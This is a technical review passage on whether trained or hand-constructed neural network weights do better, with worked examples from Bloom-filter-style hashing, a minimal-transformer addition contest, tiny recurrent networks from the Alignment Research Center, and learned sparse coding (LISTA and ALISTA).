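The Bloom filter is exactly right on most inputs and clearly wrong on a few, whereas the ReLU network is slightly wrong on nearly all. Gibson argues that the Bloom filter's approach scales much better. By the standard formula, a well-tuned Bloom filter needs about 1.44 × log₂(1/f) positions per listed item to achieve a false-positive rate of f.

Suppose 10 tokens are active out of a vocabulary of 10,000. For only one input in 100 to have a false positive, the false-positive rate per token, f, must be about one in a million, which takes about 290 positions. Making false positives a hundred times rarer takes only about 380 positions. By contrast, when a linear readout recovers many features from d neurons, the smallest possible squared leak is roughly 1/d, so making it a hundred times smaller takes roughly a hundred times as many neurons.

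The comparison isn't quite fair because the ReLU network's task is harder. A Bloom filter can reduce every positive value to 1 because the sizes don't matter. The ReLU network has to preserve the sizes, so it can't remove interference from an overlap this way.

### How the trained weights depart from the construction

The trained network's input weights form two clear groups, as in the construction, so they give each token a binary hash. The output weights of the hidden layer contain the same hashes. Every positive input weight has a negative corresponding output weight, as we would expect if the hidden layer subtracts the excess.

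The network's behaviour also fits this account. On most random inputs, it splits nearly all the probability almost equally among the correct tokens. In a small, distinct group of inputs, an extra token receives a similar share, and in the cases Gibson examined, the correct tokens had covered every position of that token's hash. Tokens with all but one position covered receive small probabilities, which tend to be similar. The network also handles more tokens than it saw in training.

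In other respects, the trained weights are less uniform than the construction. The positive input weights vary in size, and the marked positions after the hidden layer have values in a narrow range instead of exactly 1. These variations seem to compensate for one another, because the active tokens get about the same score. But the scores Gibson estimated from the hashes were less equal than the probabilities the network produced. The trained network is therefore more accurate than this explanation predicts, and the reason is unknown.

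Gibson says there is no evidence that large language models use anything similar. Balogh (2026) reports in *The Anxiety of Influence* that some attention heads in transformers appear to test whether a token has occurred before, which is the kind of test a Bloom filter performs. But attention heads are a different part of the model from the output layer, which Gibson's task imitates.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim list several puzzles that the two trained networks share, including uneven weights and better performance than designed alternatives. But Gibson reports no score for a network built from the construction, so the only measured margin between a trained code and a designed one is the 12 percent in the ReLU network.

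## Which wins at addition, trained weights or hand-written ones?

Hand-written weights win at addition by parameter count, as expected, because addition has a short exact algorithm. A person can write weights for it directly, which isn't possible in the same way for random facts. In April 2026, the smallest hand-coded transformer on AdderBoard, Papailiopoulos's addition contest, had 10 parameters, and the smallest trained one had 62. Both got every test sum right.

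### The contest

The contest grew out of an experiment in which Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents to train the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99 percent accuracy. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. Other people then entered much smaller networks, many of them designed with help from AI.

| Date (2026) | Smallest trained | Smallest hand-coded | Ratio |
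|---|---|---|---|
| First two entries | 1,644 | none | |
| Late February | 311 | 36 | 8.6 |
| AdderBoard list, April | 62 | 10 | 6.2 |
| Lowest reported by October | 57 | 5 | 11.4 |

The test consists of 10,000 random sums and ten hard cases, such as very long carries. An entry must contain self-attention and write its answer one digit at a time, with each digit fed back in as input for the next. The surrounding code must be ordinary text-generation code that would work for any other task, so the carrying can't be done in Python. Trained entries must also use a general learning algorithm. A parameter that appears in several places counts once, and fixed position encodings, which represent each token's place in the sequence, don't count.

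The two categories share a task, a test and a counting rule, but not an architecture. In the random-fact challenge, the trained network and the construction had the same architecture and differed only in their weights. On AdderBoard, entrants also choose the architecture, so the ratio compares the best designs people have found for training with the best they have found for hand-written weights.

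### Holding the whole sum in one number

The 36-parameter adder in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* led the hand-coded list in February. It reads and writes numbers in the usual order, padded with zeros, and it works in four steps:

1. An attention head gives every digit its place value. The head uses ALiBi, a standard scheme that lowers an attention score by a fixed amount for every token of distance. Attention weights are exponentials of the scores, so lowering the score by log 10 per token makes each weight a tenth of the one before. The plus sign restarts this sequence for the second number. The equals sign restarts it with a minus sign.
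2. Gated neurons multiply each digit by its place value.
3. A second layer attends equally to all tokens and so averages these products. The average is the running total divided by the number of tokens. Another head computes the same divisor, and the adder applies it to the candidate digits too, so the division makes no difference to the comparison.
4. The network compares what remains of the total with each candidate digit plus one half, and writes the closest. Because of the minus sign in step 1, every digit it writes comes off the total.

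For 478 + 356, the total after the equals sign is 400 + 70 + 8 + 300 + 50 + 6 = 834, and the answer has four digits.

| Place | Amount left | In units of that place | Closest candidate plus ½ | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 834 | 0.834 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 834 | 8.34 | 8.5 | 8 |
| Tens | 34 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Ones | 4 | 4 | 3.5 and 4.5 tie | 4 |

On the last digit the remainder is a whole number, so any nonzero remainder lies exactly between two candidates, and the adder has to round up. No step computes a carry, because the 8 and the 6 add 14 to the total and the extra ten is included when the network reads off the tens digit.

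The method needs high precision because one neuron must hold the whole total. The powers of ten must also be nearly exact, and ordinary attention would distort them because its weights always add up to 1. The adder therefore uses a variant of attention with an extra 1 in the denominator and lowers the relevant scores by 30. The denominator then stays very close to 1, and the weights keep their ratio of ten. The adder's designer doubts that a transformer could feasibly learn this method, partly because the very large output scores would make training unstable and partly because hardly anyone trains in double precision.

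### Five parameters

Santhanalakshmi Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes an adder with 5 parameters. An AI agent designed it in eight minutes, for about a dollar, and set the weights without training. The adder passed all 10,010 tests with each of three random seeds.

This adder writes the ones digit first and handles carries explicitly. One attention head averages the two digits in the current place, and a gain of 2 turns the average into their sum. A second head looks one place back and computes

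(s − o) / 3

where s is the sum of the previous pair of digits and o is the digit the network wrote for them. If that place produced no carry, o is either s or s + 1, so s − o is 0 or −1. If it did produce one, o is smaller by ten, so s − o is 10 or 9. A threshold at 1.5 separates the two cases easily, because the head's output is at least 3 with a carry and at most 0 without.

For 478 + 356, the steps are:

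| Place | Current pair | s − o from the previous place | Carry | Total | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 8 + 6 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Tens | 7 + 5 | 14 − 4 = 10 | 1 | 13 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 3 | 12 − 3 = 9 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Thousands | 0 + 0 | 7 − 8 = −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To turn 14 into 4, the network gives each digit k the score cos(2π(total − k)/10). The cosine is highest when the total and k differ by a multiple of ten, so the tens digit doesn't affect the score. Networks trained on modular addition use similar waves. The five parameters are the angle 2π/10, the gain, the position of the carry threshold, and two numbers that sharpen the attention and the threshold. No number inside the adder needs more than a couple of digits, so it avoids the precision problem of the 36-parameter design.

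### Making a small adder trainable

*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) presents the smallest trained adder so far, with 57 parameters. Zarechnev started from another entrant's 242-parameter network and shrank it in twelve steps, mostly through weight tying, which reuses the same weights in several places.

The ten digits, for instance, lie at equal intervals on an arc of a circle, so three numbers (radius, starting angle and spacing) replace a table of 20. A single matrix of ten numbers feeds digits into the attention layer, carries the MLP's result back out, and helps score the answer. The two matrices that determine the attention pattern are the same except for a rotation, which adds one parameter.

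Zarechnev found these steps one at a time by training a network, inspecting its weights for redundancy, simplifying the next design to match and training again. An early version placed the digits on an ellipse, but the ratio of its trained axes was 1.005, so he made it a circle. In the 74-parameter version, one row of the attention matrix was nearly zero, so he removed it.

Trained weights weren't always a reliable guide to which weights could be shared. Two matrices had a cosine similarity of −0.30 when trained separately, yet training found a solution that used a single matrix for both. The effect of sharing also depended on the network's size. Sharing one set of normalisation weights across the network cut accuracy to 61.5 percent at 170 parameters but worked at 74 parameters.

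Small designs also had to be trained on the right examples. A carry passes through a place only if the digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. In random ten-digit sums, a carry therefore runs from the last digit to the front only about once in two billion. Zarechnev made 80 percent of the early examples carry-heavy, then reduced their share on a fixed schedule, which ran from step 15,000 to step 45,000 for the smaller models. An earlier schedule removed the carry-heavy examples once accuracy was high, but accuracy then fell, the examples were brought back, and the cycle repeated.

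About one run in ten learned to add with 75 parameters and the old schedule, while all three runs did with 74 parameters and the new schedule. The difference is large, but three runs is a small sample, and Zarechnev lists only one random seed known to work for the 57-parameter network.

Zarechnev compares his trained 57-parameter adder with hand-coded adders of 36 to 40 parameters and attributes the ratio of 1.43 to not knowing the solution in advance. But the April list includes a hand-coded adder with 10 parameters, which raises the ratio to 5.7. The earlier ratio therefore mostly reflected how far people had got with writing weights by hand.

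In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, Liu reports a larger gap for a network that replaces attention with a weighted sum over three neighbouring places. Liu estimated that about 10 parameters set by hand would be enough, with weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, but the network he trained successfully had 181. Its first-layer weights were roughly in the ratio 1:10:100, so training found the place values. Liu attributes the gap to the difficulty of learning weights of such different sizes and to ReLU neurons that get stuck at zero.

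However, the hand-built version would be less accurate than Liu suggests. He expects 99.5 percent accuracy because only carries through several places in a row would cause errors. That figure seems to be the accuracy per digit. These errors would make about 4 percent of complete answers wrong, which is too many for AdderBoard.

### An analogue method from training

Before training, people had decided how these adders would represent digits or line up place values. Primozic, in *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, gave a network much less help. It received two eight-bit numbers as 16 separate bits and had to output the eight bits of their sum, ignoring any overflow.

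Primozic expected the trained network to build logic gates, as in a computer's adding circuit, and thought it might need eight layers to pass a carry along. It needed only three layers, with 12, 10 and 8 neurons and a total of 422 parameters. In the first layer, the weights double from each bit to the next and are the same for both numbers, so a single neuron computes the entire sum, up to a scale factor, before applying its nonlinear function. Electronic digital-to-analogue converters use the same principle.

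The first layer's activation function looks like one period of a flattened sine wave, so the neurons' outputs rise and fall as the sum grows. Binary digits also switch on and off as one counts up. The fours bit is off for 0 to 3, on for 4 to 7, off for 8 to 11 and on for 12 to 15, which matches a wave with a period of 8. For 6 + 7 = 13, that wave is in its "on" half, so it gives the right bit without any carrying. Later layers combine the waves and push the results towards −1 or 1.

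The network thus learned the main idea of the 36-parameter decimal adder, putting the whole sum into one number and reading the digits off it. Ordinary precision is enough here because the sum of two eight-bit numbers is at most 510, whereas ten-digit addition needs 11 decimal digits.

The network's design favored this solution, though, because Primozic had given it a wave-shaped activation function that he designed for binary logic. A plain sine worked much the same way, but he didn't report what happens with a ReLU. During training, he also repeatedly rounded weights that were close to simple values to make them easier to read. At the smallest size, perfect solutions depended on lucky starting weights.

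Nobody has measured a hand-built rival for this task, but one is easy to write down once the method is known. Eight sine neurons, one per output bit, could each compute

−sin(2π(n + ½) / P)

where n is the sum and P is 2 for the ones bit, 4 for the twos bit, and so on up to 256. The result is positive exactly when the bit is 1. With 16 weights and a bias for each neuron, that takes 136 parameters, about a third of the trained network's 422. The comparison slightly favours the construction, because it only has to get the signs right, while the trained network aimed for values near −1 and 1.

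### What a parameter count leaves out

A parameter count can be small because it leaves out numbers stored elsewhere. In the session after the 5-parameter adder, Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's agents got the count down to 1 within minutes by moving four of the weights into the program as constants, though they warned that a reviewer might object. A stricter counter returned the count to 5. The code for the 36-parameter adder, *TinyAdder*, also includes a version described as having 9 parameters, with a note that it stretches the rules.

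Free position encodings also contain knowledge of the task that the parameter count leaves out. The 5-parameter adder's encoding repeats every 11 tokens, the length of each number with its closing zero, which lets the network find matching digits. The 74-parameter version of MicroAdder learned an encoding with a radius of 3.56 and a rise of 0.17 per position. Zarechnev then froze these values at 3.5 and 0.15, so they no longer counted as parameters. Strictly speaking, this makes MicroAdder a hybrid, although AdderBoard's rules treat it as trained.

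Paradigm's rival contest, described in *About the Addition Competition*, also counts frozen parameters and most stored tables of numbers. If MicroAdder stored its ten frozen numbers as parameters, it would have 67 under that rule instead of 57. Stricter counting would also raise the totals for the hand-coded entries, several of which use uncounted encodings, so it would not clearly favour either side.

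A trained network can take less storage than a hand-written one with fewer parameters if its weights need less numerical precision. The hand-written adder with 36 parameters stores each at 64 bits, for a total of 2,304 bits, while the trained adder with 57 parameters takes 1,824 bits at the usual 32 bits each. But the hand-written adder with 5 parameters needs only 160 bits at 32 bits each, so the best hand-written adder still takes less storage than the best trained one.

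The trained count also depends on a great deal of human work separate from gradient descent. Several people had noticed that accuracy collapsed below about 800 parameters, and Papailiopoulos lists this among the contest's findings. Trained entries have since become more than ten times smaller, largely through better architectures, weight sharing and training examples. So 57 parameters is the size of the smallest design found so far that gradient descent can train to add, not a minimum for gradient descent in general.

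Hand-written weights win on size because their designers already know how to add. Training has the advantage when the algorithm isn't known, or when the obvious one isn't the best for a network, as with Primozic's logic gates. The leading entries all score 100 percent on the contest's test, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them.

*Beyond Ground States* (2026) compares the speed of learned and standard hand-designed versions of a different kind of adder, made of probabilistic bits. These bits flip at random but favour states that represent correct sums. The adder can also run backwards, from a sum to two numbers that produce it. In reverse, the learned version needed fewer updates than the standard design at every width from 6 to 32 bits. Running forwards, it needed more, with 1.07 times as many at 6 bits and 2.12 times as many at 32.

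A model can also combine trained and hand-written weights. Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Weight-Space Micromachines*, had AI agents write small modules, including a calculator, directly into weights and attach them to a language model. When trained by reinforcement learning with the modules attached, the model scored 80 percent on a test of school mathematics problems, compared with 68 percent when trained without them. Other modules detect mistakes or let the model retry a problem and vote on the answer, so the calculator may account for only part of the gain.

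## Can people build a better network after taking a trained one apart?

People can sometimes build a better network after taking a trained one apart. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a group that tries to explain neural networks mathematically, studied three small trained networks and then wrote weights by hand that made fewer mistakes than each of them. However, the largest of their constructions also had more neurons. On another task, a trained network used a trick that the experimenters hadn't thought of, and copying it let them solve the task with two neurons instead of six.

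### The second-largest of two numbers

The three networks come from *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks that the Alignment Research Center published in January 2026 as test cases for explaining networks completely. Each network reads a list of numbers one at a time and must give the position of the second-largest. For the list 3, 1, 5, 4, the answer is the fourth position.

They are recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step and carry their neurons' values over to the next:

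h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(A hₜ + w xₜ)

scores = R hₙ

Here xₜ is the next number on the list, and hₜ holds the neurons' values before the network reads it. The matrix A feeds those values back in, and w adds the new number. After the last number, the readout R gives one score per position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. With d neurons and n numbers, w has d weights, A has d² and R has nd. The network has no biases.

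The smallest network has two neurons and reads two numbers, so it has 10 parameters. Every weight in the hand-built version is 1 or −1. If the neurons have the values p and q, a new number x changes them to

new p = ReLU(x − p + q)

new q = ReLU(−x + p − q)

At the end, the first position gets the score p − q and the second gets q − p.

| Input | p, q after the first number | p, q after the second number | Scores | Answer |
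|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, 1 | second position |
| (1, 2) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −1 | first position |

Both answers are right, since the second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. The method works for all numbers. After the first step, p − q equals the first number, because a positive number goes into p and a negative one goes into q with its sign reversed. After the second step, p − q equals the second number minus the first, so the method picks the first position exactly when the first number is smaller.

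The trained network uses nearly the same method but gets about one random input in 13,000 wrong. Rescaling its neurons makes its input weights 1 and −1 without changing the outputs. All its other weights then have the same signs as in the construction, but their sizes differ. In A, the negative weights lie between −1 and 0, and the positive ones are at least 1.

These deviations do no harm if they cancel. With invented numbers, let the trained neurons hold x₁ − 0.9x₀ and 1.2x₀ − x₁ at the end, and let the readout count the first neuron twice as heavily as the second. The difference between the scores is then

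(1.2x₀ − x₁) − 2(x₁ − 0.9x₀) = 3x₀ − 3x₁

which has the right sign for any two numbers close enough together to switch on both neurons. In the real network, the two coefficients that should be equal differ by about 1 part in 2,000. It therefore goes wrong only when the two numbers are almost the same. The construction avoids the need for any balancing by making the weights exactly 1 and −1.

Removing this last error would barely have lowered the loss that gradient descent minimised. That loss depends on the probability the network gives the right answer, and for two nearly equal numbers this is close to one half whichever answer the network favours. The researchers compare only accuracy, and the construction might well have a higher loss than the trained network. On the input (2, 1), the construction's scores of −1 and 1 give the right answer a probability of only 88 percent. Multiplying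 R by ten would bring that close to 100 percent without changing any answers.

### Three numbers, then ten

The trained network for four neurons and three numbers has 32 parameters and is right 98.5 percent of the time. The researchers analysed it using approximate symmetries in its weights, which let them treat several cases as one. The construction they built from this analysis is right 99.99 percent of the time, so it makes about 150 times fewer mistakes. They mention extra neurons only for their largest construction, so this one is presumably the same size as the trained network. If so, it is the clearest of the three examples. The trained network's errors are too frequent to blame on near-ties alone, and understanding the weights let the researchers remove almost all of them.

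The largest of the three has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers. It has 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3 percent. Here the Alignment Research Center could follow only part of the mechanism, beginning with two neurons that keep track of the largest number so far. They are numbers 2 and 4 in the network, and to a good approximation they follow two rules:

- Neuron 2 becomes the sum of the old neurons 2 and 4.
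- Neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x − that same sum).

Neuron 2 holds the maximum from before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. Their sum is always the running maximum, starting from zero.

Neurons 7, 6 and 1 then compare the latest number with different maxima. Neuron 7 subtracts it from the maximum of the whole list so far. Neuron 6 does the same but ignores the second-latest number, which it can do simply because neuron 2 is one step out of date. Neuron 1 ignores the third-latest number, and gets the maximum it needs by adding neurons 2, 4 and 6 and subtracting neuron 7. On the list 3, 1, 5, 4 the five neurons take these values:

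| Latest number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, neuron 7 is 5 − 4 = 1. Neuron 6 leaves out the 5, so the largest remaining number is the 4 itself and the difference is 0. Neuron 1 leaves out the 1, which doesn't change the maximum.

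The researchers call these quantities *leave-one-out maxima*. They are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest. For 3, 1, 5, 4, the four leave-one-out maxima are 5, 5, 4 and 5. The smallest of these, 4, is at the position of the largest number and equals the second-largest number.

Researchers have identified only a few neurons of this type in the trained network. The construction completes the series with 22 neurons that form the leave-one-out maxima for all ten positions, and it reaches 99 percent. The final maxima alone don't determine where the second-largest number was, because the lists 4, 1, 5, 3 and 1, 4, 5, 3 both produce 5, 5, 4 and 5 but have different answers. The network must also carry over information from earlier steps.

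Some of the remaining 1 percent may come from starting the maximum at zero. If at most one of the ten numbers is positive, the second-largest is negative, and a maximum that starts at zero misses it. For random numbers equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens 11 times in 1,024, or 1.1 percent of the time. That is about the construction's error rate, although the researchers don't say which inputs it gets wrong.

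### Why 99 percent against 95.3 isn't a fair win

A network with 22 neurons and ten positions has 22 + 484 + 220 = 726 parameters by the formula above, 68 percent more than the trained network's 432. Extra neurons could easily help a trained network too, so a fair test would need either a construction with 16 neurons or a trained network with 22, but the researchers report neither.

The trained score also comes from a single network, which the group had trained before it standardised its code. The collection includes five more networks of the same shape, trained from different random starts, and the best of them might score higher. A parameter count may be unfair to the construction if many of its weights are zero or repeat the same few values, as in the two-neuron case.

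The construction also doesn't explain the trained network. The researchers found simple connections for five of the 16 neurons, but most of the other 11 are densely connected. They couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the construction. They also require more of an explanation than a high score. They want to calculate the trained network's accuracy, including its mistakes, from its weights. A better network built on a cleaner plan lacks the imperfections that this calculation has to capture.

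### Later attempts on the 16 neurons

One of the readers who took up the problem in the comments on *AlgZoo* looked at neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. He or she found that the largest number so far and the second-largest so far (or zero, if the second-largest is negative) predict what the recurrent weights feed into these neurons. The coefficients depend on how many steps ago the largest number arrived. The formula accounts for 99.2 percent of the variation overall, but only about 95 percent in some subsets. The reader hadn't studied most of the other neurons and didn't know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

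When Martin Keane set every input except the two largest to zero, the trained network's accuracy rose to 100 percent. So the network's basic method works, and its errors come from interference by the smaller inputs. But removing almost any neuron badly reduced its accuracy.

In Keane's account, the network's hidden state moves along a spiral as it reads the input, and the readout converts the angle of the spiral into a position, much as the angle of a clock hand gives the time. To avoid outputting the position of the largest number by mistake, the network uses a correction about a quarter as large as the main signal. The sign of the correction depends on whether the largest or the second-largest number came first. This method looks quite different from a set of ten leave-one-out maxima.

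An angle can represent any number of positions in two dimensions, whereas the construction makes a separate feature for each position. This could explain how the trained network works with only 16 neurons, and why the other numbers on the list can interfere with its output. Nobody has tested this explanation by building a network around a spiral.

Keane then noticed that after a large input, the set of active neurons follows a fairly stable sequence. When the active set is known, the whole computation reduces to matrix multiplication. Three directions account for 94 to 98 percent of the variation in the scores when the largest number comes first, and one direction accounts for 87 to 93 percent in the opposite order. But each ordered pair of positions has its own matrix, and ten positions give 90 pairs, so this is still far from a short procedure.

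None of these attempts produced a 16-neuron construction that beats the trained network. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) describes the group's later public contest, which concerns larger networks with random weights.

### Recognising famous names by voting

In a second line of work from 2026, two researchers designed a network by hand, trained another of the same size to see whether it would work the same way, and built a third from what they found. The networks had to recognise eight famous athletes. The input is a first name and a last name, each marked by a 1 in its own position, and the network must decide whether both belong to the same athlete. For example, it should accept Peyton Manning and Babe Ruth but reject Peyton Ruth.

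Their first construction has six neurons. Each athlete gets a codeword of three neurons, and the athlete's first and last names each connect to all three with a weight of 1. Every neuron has a bias of −1, so it is active only if it receives both a first name and a last name. Adler and Shavit call this arrangement output channels, with one codeword for each AND. Each active neuron adds 1 to the score for "famous", and the network accepts the pair if the score exceeds 2.5.

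Peyton Manning's codeword is neurons 1, 3 and 5. Each of these computes ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, so the pair gets three votes and a score of 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. Babe Ruth's codeword is neurons 1, 2 and 3. For Peyton Ruth, only neurons 1 and 3 receive both names, so the score is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and the network rejects the pair. Babe Jordan gets no votes and a score of −2.5, so the network rejects some wrong pairs by a much larger margin than others.

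The codewords come from binary numbers. The first three neurons encode an athlete's number in binary, and the last three encode the same number with every bit flipped. Every codeword therefore has exactly three neurons, and no two codewords share all three. Doubling the number of athletes adds only two neurons, so 64 athletes need 12.

### The cancelling trick

The trained six-neuron network only partly used this method. A couple of its neurons followed it by voting for famous pairs. Others worked in twos to vote against pairs that don't belong together, which the researchers hadn't expected.

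Here each first name has its own score, and the matching last name has the opposite score. For example, Babe gets 1 and Ruth −1, Peyton 2 and Manning −2, and Michael 3 and Jordan −3. One neuron computes ReLU(s), where s is the sum of the two scores, and another computes ReLU(−s). Their outputs add up to |s|.

The researchers realised that one such pair of neurons could do the whole job, and built a network with nothing else in it. If the network accepts a pair whenever 0.5 minus both neurons' values is positive, the same two examples come out as follows:

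| Names | Sum s | ReLU(s) | ReLU(−s) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | famous |
| Peyton Ruth | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | not famous |

As in the first construction for random facts, the right answer is the one for which the neurons output zero. For eight athletes, the change reduces the network from six neurons to two and from 109 weights and biases to 37. The number of neurons stays at two however many athletes there are.

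These numbers make the comparison with training look more one-sided than it is. The researchers report no difference in accuracy between the networks, and the trained one had six neurons available, while training did not reward using only two. The idea for their second construction, which improves on their first, came from gradient descent.

### What the trick costs

The two-neuron network uses fewer neurons by storing more information in each weight. The voting network stores an athlete's number in binary, one digit per neuron, so weights of 0 and 1 are enough. The cancelling network stores the whole number in a single weight, which must be different for every athlete. A million athletes would need a million different weights, or at least 20 bits per weight. If all these weights lay between −1 and 1, the closest two would be at most about two millionths apart, and a tiny amount of noise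 could make the network classify a wrong pair as famous.

The method is guaranteed to work only if no two famous people share a first or last name. Suppose the famous people are Michael Jordan, Michael Johnson and Magic Johnson. If Michael scores 3, Jordan and Johnson must both score −3, so Magic must score 3. "Magic Jordan" then also adds up to zero, and the network accepts a person who doesn't exist. The random-fact challenge has the same problem on a larger scale.

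The network also discards the person's identity. Both neurons output zero for every famous pair, so a later layer that receives only their output can't distinguish Peyton Manning from Babe Ruth or determine which sport either played. In the voting network, the two names activate different sets of neurons, with 1, 3 and 5 active for one and 1, 2 and 3 for the other. The researchers expect that networks that need the person's identity for further computation would have to keep at least part of the voting method, but they haven't shown this in a trained network.

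Gradient descent can find the two-neuron solution, but not easily. The researchers trained networks with two LeakyReLU neurons, which let a small fraction of each negative value through. Training found the solution reliably when the scores started negative. From other starting points it tended to get stuck, and it needed an aggressive step-size schedule or the noise from training on small random batches.

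The solution is fairly stable once found. Adding random noise of about 10 percent to every weight lowered the accuracy, but further training restored a perfect score. Recovery became increasingly difficult with more noise.

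## Where has theory caught up with training?

Theory has caught up or nearly caught up with training on at least three tasks: recovering a sparse list of numbers from a few measurements, adding numbers modulo p, and compressing sparse features. In each case, theorists found formulas for most or all of the weights after trained networks had shown what was possible.

### Recovering a sparse list of numbers

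Suppose x is a list of M numbers, most of them zero, and we can measure only N weighted sums of them, with N smaller than M. The measurements are b = Dx, where D is a known matrix called the *dictionary*. Many lists fit the same measurements, so one looks for a sparse list that fits, usually by minimising

½‖b − Dx‖² + λ‖x‖₁

The first term penalises a bad fit. The second is λ times the sum of the absolute values in x, which pushes entries to zero. This is *sparse coding*, and a standard algorithm for it is ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. It starts with x = 0 and repeats

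x ← η(x + (1/L) Dᵀ(b − Dx))

where L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. The function η moves every entry towards zero by λ/L, and sets it to exactly zero if it was closer than that.

Take two measurements of three entries, where the columns of D are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If only the third entry is active, with the value 1, the measurements are (0.6, 0.8). The list (0.6, 0.8, 0) would fit them equally well. With λ = 0.2, ISTA goes through these values:

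| Steps | First entry | Second entry | Third entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 21 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

It finds the right entry, but slowly, and the penalty keeps the final value at 0.8 instead of 1.

Each step of ISTA multiplies by fixed matrices and applies a threshold, as a network layer does, so ISTA stopped after 16 steps is a 16-layer construction. In *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, Gregor and LeCun (2010) kept this architecture but trained the matrices and thresholds to predict the optimal sparse code. They called the result LISTA, for learned ISTA.

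They tested LISTA on image patches of 10 by 10 pixels against FISTA, a faster version of ISTA. After one step, LISTA's squared error was 1.50 for codes with 100 entries, compared with 21 for FISTA. FISTA needed 18 steps to match one LISTA step, and 35 when the codes had 400 entries. At 400 entries, a LISTA step takes about twice as many multiplications as a FISTA step, but that accounts for little of the difference.

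Gregor and LeCun argue that LISTA does better because it only has to work for inputs like its training examples, while ISTA has to work for every possible input. The advantage also depends on stopping after a few steps. They trained a version of a second algorithm, which updates one entry at a time. When the trained version's matrices started from random values, it did worse than the original algorithm over a large number of steps.

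### From four million trained numbers to three

Theorists then worked out which of LISTA's weights really needed training. *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* (2018) proved that if LISTA is to converge to the right answer, its two matrices must become linked in the deeper layers, so that one of them determines the other. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALISTA*, showed that the remaining matrix doesn't need training either. They compute a matrix W from the dictionary alone:

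minimise ‖WᵀD‖² subject to wᵢ · dᵢ = 1 for every column i

The constraint makes each entry respond fully to its own signal, and the minimisation makes it respond as little as possible to the others. The update becomes

x ← η(x + γWᵀ(b − Dx))

and training only sets the step size γ and the threshold for each layer. For 16 layers and 250 measurements of 500 entries, this reduces the trained numbers from about 4.1 million to 32, so ALISTA is a hybrid with very little left to train.

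In the example with three entries, the first two columns of W are (1, −0.29) and (−0.35, 1), and the third is the same as in D. The active third entry now sends signals of 0.37 and 0.59 to the other two, instead of 0.6 and 0.8. With γ = 1, a threshold of 0.6 removes both in the first step and leaves (0, 0, 0.4). If the threshold then shrinks along with the error, the error falls by 40 percent at every step, and after ten steps the third entry is 0.994. (This input is a favourable one. If only the second entry were active, its signal to the third would still be 0.8.)

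Liu and colleagues compared ALISTA with LISTA and two intermediate versions on 1,000 test signals in which about a tenth of the entries were non-zero. Without noise, ALISTA ended with the lowest error, and LISTA, which had the most trained weights, clearly had the highest. ALISTA took 6 minutes to train, while the strongest earlier version took about an hour and a half.

They also prove that ALISTA's error can shrink by a constant factor per layer, and that no weights that avoid switching on wrong entries can do fundamentally better. But the first proof requires fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 non-zero entries, where μ is the largest interference between two entries. For 250 measurements of 500 entries, μ can't be smaller than about 0.045, by the same kind of limit that Borobia and colleagues give for leaks. The guarantee therefore covers at most 11 non-zero entries, while the test signals had about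 50. ALISTA's design came from the theory, and it works well on these signals even though no one has proved that it should.

Training soon regained an advantage. ALISTA's step sizes and thresholds suit the average input, so Behrens, Sauder and Jung trained a small recurrent network to choose them for each input (*Neurally Augmented ALISTA*, 2020). This lowered the error, and the improvement grew as the number of measurements fell.

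A year later, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning is All You Need for LISTA*, replaced that network with formulas. Their threshold, for example, is proportional to an estimate of the remaining error calculated from the measurements. They also added momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. According to their theory, if a network's error shrinks by 10 percent per layer without momentum, adding momentum can eventually raise that to about 32 percent.

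HyperLISTA is a construction with only three fitted constants, and a grid search found better values for them than gradient descent did. The network had a lower error than ALISTA and the version by Behrens and colleagues, including on signals that were denser, larger or noisier than those used for tuning. Chen and colleagues warn that it may do badly on real images, because a sparse linear model is too simple to describe them.

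The choice of target also matters. *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (2019) reported that ALISTA failed in its setup. This is probably because, as Chen and colleagues point out, ALISTA converges to the true signal, not to the minimiser of the penalised objective. In the small example, the true signal is 1 and the minimiser is 0.8. Someone who wants the minimiser, or who has no true signals to train on, can't simply use ALISTA.

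### When the dictionary is unknown

Interpretability researchers have a harder version of the problem because they don't start with the dictionary. They often use a *sparse autoencoder*, which learns both a dictionary of features from a language model's activations and a one-layer encoder that produces the sparse code in a single pass. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes this method as an approximation to sparse coding that is exact only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

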